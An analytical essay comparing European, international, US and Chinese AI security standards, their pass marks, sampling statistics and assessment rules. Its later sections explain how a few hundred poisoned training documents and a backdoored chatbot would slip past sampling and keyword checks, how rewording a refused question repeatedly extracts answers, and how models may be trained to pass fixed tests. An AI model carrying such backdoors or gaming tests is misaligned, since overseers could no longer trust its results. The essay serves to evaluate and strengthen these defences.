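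Suppose a bank could have its staff phone every new customer's employer for €100,000 a year. If it expects fraud rings to cost it €40,000 a year, it can decline to make the calls. If it put the chance of an attack ten times higher, the calls would be worth the money. The result depends on an estimate that no outsider can check and a tolerance that the bank chooses, so two banks with the same software and customers could take quite different precautions and both conform. The provision doesn't require a bank to write down why it rejected the control.

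A standard has to make some allowance for cost, since a company could always spend more on security. The allowance also helped this standard win acceptance. NCSC's slides, *AI Cyber Security Code of Practice and Technical Standard*, attribute the AI industry's support to its "reasonable/proportionate requirements". The weakness is that the company weighs its own costs against its own losses. A better provision would require operators to count harm to outsiders and record the comparison.

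CEN-CENELEC also states that no provider can eliminate every risk and that the draft offers no guarantee against all attacks. This is accurate, given how many defended image classifiers still fail. It would become an excuse only if a provider could cite it after any failure. Acceptance criteria guard against this if the provider sets them before testing. Unlike a company that never tested, a company that tested its model with 300 planted loans and then fell victim to 5,000 real ones had openly accepted that risk.

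### Can anyone check?

TS 104 216, ETSI's document on assessing conformity with EN 304 223, was still in development in January 2026, according to *ETSI sets out new European standard to strengthen AI cyber security*, an article by the British technology trade association techUK. ETSI lists TS 104 216 among references that are "not required for conformance", so a company can claim to meet EN 304 223 without using the assessment method. Customers should ask whether the company used it.

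Some provisions are easy to check without a method. Anyone can see whether a developer has published a policy for reporting vulnerabilities, and an auditor can ask for the incident plan and the date of its last test. It is much harder to verify that all staff "maintain awareness of the latest security threats". Developers must also test every model they release as part of a security assessment, but the provision requires no particular result, so a model that did badly could still conform. Critics can fairly object that the documents produced under such duties may not show whether a company was careful.

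Defenders of broad duties can reply that fixed tests quickly become outdated as attacks change. The image classifier defences that failed in 2018 had all passed their developers' own tests, so they would have met a standard that prescribed those tests. Systems change too, and ETSI (2026) argues that audits at a single point in time are no longer sufficient for systems that companies keep updating and retraining. A yearly audit of the credit score would examine only one of its 12 versions. ETSI's answer is TS 104 008, a specification for automated, continuous assessment.

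The reply is a good reason not to name particular attacks in a standard, but a poor reason to avoid measurement. Continuous assessment needs more numbers than a yearly audit. A program that checks the credit model every month can compare a result of 8.8% with a limit of 8.5%, but it can't test whether protection is "appropriate". A standard could require every provider to state the attacker it assumed, the measure it used, the limit it set and the date of the test. A separate document could list the attacks to try, and its editors could update it every few months.

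ETSI already has part of this arrangement. *Certification and Evaluation*, a catalogue from the Cypriot research centre KIOS, lists an ETSI document from February 2025 that describes types of test and quality criteria for machine learning systems. ETSI has also announced a technical report, TR 104 159, that will apply EN 304 223 to generative AI and be more prescriptive "where necessary", but a technical report can't add binding limits to the standard.

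NIST's AI security guidance is also voluntary, and it changes faster than the standards that cite it. ETSI refers readers to NIST's taxonomy of attacks and its AI Risk Management Framework, a general guide from 2023. EN 304 223 cites the 2023 edition of the taxonomy, which NIST had replaced before ETSI adopted the standard, and lists a 2022 draft of the framework alongside the final version. In December 2025 NIST also released a preliminary draft of a "Cyber AI Profile", which selects the goals in its general Cybersecurity Framework that matter for AI. The draft covers protecting AI systems, using AI for defence and resisting attacks carried out with AI.

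### Accidents, insiders and bias

An accident can do the same damage as the fraud ring. If a bank mislabels 300 defaulted loans as repaid, and those borrowers share a rare feature, the model will learn to trust that feature. ISO/IEC 27090 would give limited help here. ISO27001security criticises it for focusing on deliberate attacks and largely ignoring design flaws, bugs and power failures. The European draft has a clause on model flaws, but its definition of cybersecurity refers to "malicious third parties". Another paragraph of Article 15 covers ordinary errors and faults. EN 304 223 is broader because it also requires systems to withstand unexpected inputs and system failure.

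Omitting insiders is more serious, because they need no clever attack. An analyst at the credit company could edit the training records, and isn't obviously a "third party". ISO27001security finds that the international standard also mostly ignores insider threats. EN 304 223 again does somewhat better, requiring access controls for data and models, and separate development environments in which people have only the permissions they need.

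The European draft deliberately leaves out most ordinary IT security. For example, a thief who downloads the model file from an unprotected server gets a more complete copy than any customer could extract through queries, but CEN-CENELEC leaves the protection of that server to conventional security standards. Other documents are starting to cover these areas. SecurityWorldMarket's *ETSI releases standard on Securing AI computing platforms* (2026) describes a specification for the computers that companies use to train and run models. The European Commission's *First European standard published to support the Cyber Resilience Act* reports that the first standard for the EU's law on the security of digital products came out on 18 November 2026. This division makes sense for specialists, but a small provider has to work out for itself which documents together cover its whole system.

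Bias is also left to other standards, and EN 304 223 has no provision on it. This matters because security measures can affect some groups more than others. Suppose 60% of loan applicants under 25 are new customers, compared with 15% of older applicants. The €2,000 limit on loans to new customers, which protects the banks from the fraud ring, would then affect young applicants four times as often. A bias test that compared only approval rates would miss this, because the limit reduces the size of loans and not the number approved.

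## China's standard with numerical pass marks

China's standard for generative AI sets numerical pass marks, whereas the European drafts mostly let providers decide what result is good enough. The Chinese standard covers services that produce text, images, audio or video for the public. The State Administration for Market Regulation and the Standardization Administration of China issued it in April 2025 as *Basic Safety Requirements for Generative Artificial Intelligence Services* (GB/T 45654-2025), and it took effect that November.

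The "T" means the standard is recommended, but it supports the official process that many public AI services in China must go through. It would apply to a public chatbot that gives careers advice, but probably not to the CV tool, which only returns a score to employers.

### The pass marks

An item passes if it contains none of the risks on the standard's list.

| What the assessor checks | Sample | Pass mark |
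|---|---|---|
| Each data source, before and after collection | Not fixed | At most 5% "illegal and unhealthy" content |
| Training data, read by people | 4,000 items of each type, such as text or images | At least 96% pass |
| Training data, checked by software | 10% of all items | At least 98% pass |
| The model's answers | 1,000 questions judged by people and 1,000 by software, from a bank of at least 2,000 | At least 90% pass |
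| Questions the model should refuse | 300 from a bank of at least 500 | At least 95% refused |
| Questions the model should answer | 300 from a bank of at least 500 | At most 5% refused |

The 90% pass mark is stricter than it looks, because the questions are about risky subjects and the test applies to the model's raw output, before any filter. A model that fails one in ten of these questions will normally do much better on everyday ones.

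The last two tests balance each other, because a chatbot that refused every question would pass the first of them and fail the second. The questions a chatbot should answer cover China's political system, history and ethnic groups, as well as gender, age, occupation and health.

All of the pass marks were already requirements in *Basic Safety Requirements for Generative Artificial Intelligence Services* (2024), a technical document (TC260-003) from TC260, the national committee on cybersecurity standards. The 2025 version keeps only the 5% limit and the 90% pass mark in its main text and moves the rest to an appendix "for reference", so a provider could presumably use another method and still conform.

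The 2025 version also adds a duty to check models regularly for backdoors and deal with any that turn up. This duty has no pass mark. The assessor reads the provider's technical plans and its records of past checks, but doesn't plant a trigger to see whether the checks work. The duty to monitor inputs for adversarial attacks and data theft is assessed the same way.

### Discriminatory answers and unequal treatment

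The list has 31 risks. Eight are violations of "socialist core values", including inciting people to overthrow the socialist system, harming the national image, and promoting terrorism or pornography. Nine are types of discrimination, with one each for ethnicity, belief, nationality, region, gender, age, occupation and health, and one for all other types. The rest are commercial violations, violations of other people's rights, and inaccurate or unhelpful answers in services such as medical information.

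The question bank must contain at least 50 questions on each type of discrimination, but no type has its own pass mark. If a bank of 2,000 questions has 50 on gender discrimination, a random sample of 1,000 would contain about 25 of them. A chatbot could fail all 25 and still score 97.5% overall. It could fail every question on four of the nine types and still score about 90%.

The test also looks for discriminatory content, which is different from bias, meaning a systematic difference in treatment. Suppose the careers chatbot recommends nursing to women and engineering to men with the same school results. No single answer insults anyone, so a reviewer reading the answers one by one would probably pass them all. To find the pattern, a tester would have to send pairs of questions that differ only in the person's sex and compare the recommendations. Neither version of the standard describes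 such a test.

### Records of training data

The same agencies issued a companion standard on training data, GB/T 45652-2025, *网络安全技术 生成式人工智能预训练和优化训练数据安全规范* (2025). It repeats the 96% and 98% pass marks, this time in the main text.

The standard's most useful addition is a stricter duty to keep records. Every sample from a website must carry the address of the page or of the sample itself, which ETSI only recommends. Providers must also label each batch of training data so that they can trace its contents.

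The companion standard is weaker on poisoning itself. It describes two kinds of attack, one that makes a model worse overall and one that plants samples with a particular feature to cause particular errors. But it only recommends screening for them, and the assessor can treat the check as optional.

The standard also bears on the dispute over distillation. Developers who fine-tune a model on another AI service's output must record that service's provider and version, and when they obtained the data. A Chinese developer that followed this rule while copying Claude would have created evidence of the copying. The standard doesn't require anyone to publish these records, and it is unclear whether developers may use the data if the service's terms ban such use.

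Each source must supply at least 1% of the data of its type, and GB/T 45654 counts a single domain name as a source. Taken literally, this would limit a developer to 100 websites for all its Chinese text, so "source" in the 1% rule probably means a broad category, such as websites, purchased data or users.

### How a provider shows compliance

Under TC260-003, a provider could assess itself or hire someone else to do it. It had to mark every clause as "conforms", "does not conform" or "not applicable", attach evidence and submit the report when it filed its service with the authorities. For a self-assessment, the company's legal representative and the people responsible for safety and for legal compliance all had to sign the report. A provider that missed a pass mark could still submit a report, with its reasons and a plan for improvement. The document doesn't specify whether the regulator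 should reject the service in that case. The 2025 standard drops the chapter containing these rules but gives assessors a method and an expected result for each group of requirements.

Services with their own models must file, while applications that call a model someone else has filed need only register with a local office. *关于发布生成式人工智能服务已备案信息的公告（2026年9月至10月）* (2026), a notice from the Cyberspace Administration of China (国家网信办), gives totals of 1,245 filed services and 955 registered applications as of 31 October 2026. MLex's *China's generative AI registry expands as filings, registrations surge in 2025* (2026) gives totals of 748 and 435 for the end of 2025. Providers must display the model's name and its filing or registration number.

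The regulator has asked for much more than the minimum. Language Log's *Government dampers on AI in the PRC* quotes a July 2024 *Wall Street Journal* report that companies had to prepare 20,000 to 70,000 test questions, plus 5,000 to 10,000 that the model would refuse. About half of the questions to be refused concerned political ideology and criticism of the Communist Party.

The cybersecurity bureau of the Ministry of Public Security treats filing as an entry procedure, not as proof of safety. In December 2026 it said that a company building on a filed model must still do its own safety assessment, and it complained of companies that adopt rules on paper but don't apply them (Yicai, *公安部网安局：生成式人工智能安全 需要我们共同维护*, 2026).

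### What a sample of 4,000 can find

If 96% of a random sample of 4,000 items pass, the 95% margin of error is

1.96 × √(0.96 × 0.04 / 4,000) = 0.006,

or about 0.6 percentage points. That is precise enough for common faults. A collection in which 97% of items are clean will almost certainly pass, and one in which 95% are clean has about a 1 in 500 chance. The smaller tests are rougher, with margins of about 1.9 points for 1,000 answers and 2.5 points for 300 refusals.

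Repeated sampling weakens even the large test, and neither version limits how many samples a provider may draw. A collection that is 95.5% clean should fail, but it has about a 7% chance of passing on one sample and about a 50% chance of passing at least once in ten attempts.

Rare faults are another matter. Suppose an attacker has planted 250 documents, the number that was enough for a simple backdoor in the 2025 experiment, among a billion. The chance that a sample of 4,000 contains even one is

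1 − (1 − 250 / 1,000,000,000)^4,000 ≈ 0.001,

or 1 in 1,000. For a 95% chance of including one, people would have to read about 12 million documents. At a minute each, that would take 100 people about a year, and they might not recognise the document when they saw it.

The software check covers 10% of the data, so it would process about 25 of the planted documents. But it searches for keywords and content related to the listed risks, and a web address followed by random words contains neither. Even if it flagged all 25, the collection would still pass, because they would be 25 items out of 100 million. A percentage pass mark is the wrong rule for this kind of fault, and one confirmed planted document should start an investigation whatever the overall score.

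Testing the model's answers has the same weakness, since a backdoored chatbot behaves normally on 1,000 questions that don't contain the trigger. An attacker can also reword a question after a refusal and try again. If the model had an independent 95% chance of refusing each rewording of a forbidden question, an attacker who tried 50 rewordings would have a 92% chance of getting at least one answer.

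### The argument over fixed numbers

Fixed pass marks make disputes quicker to settle. A provider whose model scores 88% fails, and can't argue that it had chosen a wider tolerance, as it could under the draft European standard on bias. The checks are also quick. At a minute per item, one person could read 4,000 training items, 1,000 answers and 600 refusal tests in about 93 hours. Regulators have over a thousand services on file, so they need checks of roughly that size.

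Developers may train their models just to pass the test. GB/T 45654 comes close to encouraging this, because it suggests using a bank of risky questions to improve the model and then testing the model again. It doesn't require providers to keep the final test questions out of training. A model can learn good answers to 2,000 questions and still fail on a new one, and monthly updates to the bank only partly address this problem.

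Regulators could avoid this by keeping their own test questions secret. A laboratory in Guangdong has built a set of about a million questions, according to *广东：已备案195款大模型，位居全国前列* (2026), from the Shenzhen news site 深圳新闻网. Companies' self-checks, verification at filing and later inspections all use the set, so its value as an independent test depends on whether companies can see the questions inspectors will use.

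Whether a model meets the pass marks also depends a good deal on judgement. The provider writes the questions and the rules for deciding what counts as a fault. The same model could fail with a strict reviewer who finds 120 faults in 1,000 answers and pass with a lenient one who finds 80. The provider also decides which questions belong in the refusal bank, so it can move an awkward question about history there and count a refusal as a success.

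Judging answers with software doesn't eliminate errors. A public test platform in Shanghai, which covers discrimination and bias, judges rule-breaking outputs with at least 95% accuracy, according to the city's economic commission (上海经信委, *上海市信息安全测评认证中心发布全国首个生成式人工智能安全测试公共服务平台*, 2026). Suppose 8% of a model's answers are faulty and the software misjudges 5% of both faulty and sound answers. It would correctly flag 7.6% of all answers and wrongly flag 4.6%, so the model would score 87.8% and fail. If the software instead misjudged 5% of all answers, and every mistake was a missed fault, a model with 14% faulty answers would score 91% and pass. A standard that sets a pass mark should therefore also limit judging errors.

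Critics outside China object most to the political rules. Woo (2025), in *China is worried AI threatens party rule*, attributes the controls to concern that AI could threaten the Communist Party's power. The Georgetown University centre that translated the 2024 draft of the companion standard, *Safety Specifications for Generative Artificial Intelligence Pre-Training and Fine-Tuning Data* (2024), notes that the standard's idea of safety includes censoring criticism of party rule. An overall score of 93% doesn't show a buyer whether the other 7% were slurs against a minority or accurate remarks about a government failure. The sampling method doesn't depend on this list of risks, so another country could use it with different risks and a separate pass mark for each.

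### Outside tests of Chinese models

Reporters Without Borders put the same politically sensitive questions to three Chinese chatbots, DeepSeek, Ernie and Qwen, in simplified Chinese from accounts set to New York. Its report, *Controlling information in the age of AI*, describes propaganda and censorship as "baked into" such chatbots.

Chinese rules can't be the whole explanation for political refusals. The Oversight Board, which reviews Meta's content decisions, tested ten models from DeepSeek and five American companies. Fortune (2026) reports that the models refused 34% of requests for political criticism involving China and four other countries with restrictive speech laws, compared with 14% for five freer countries. These are averages over all ten models, so they don't show how often DeepSeek refused.

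Both tests were about political speech. Neither compared how the models treat people from different groups, so they don't show whether the careers chatbot would give a woman the same advice as a man.
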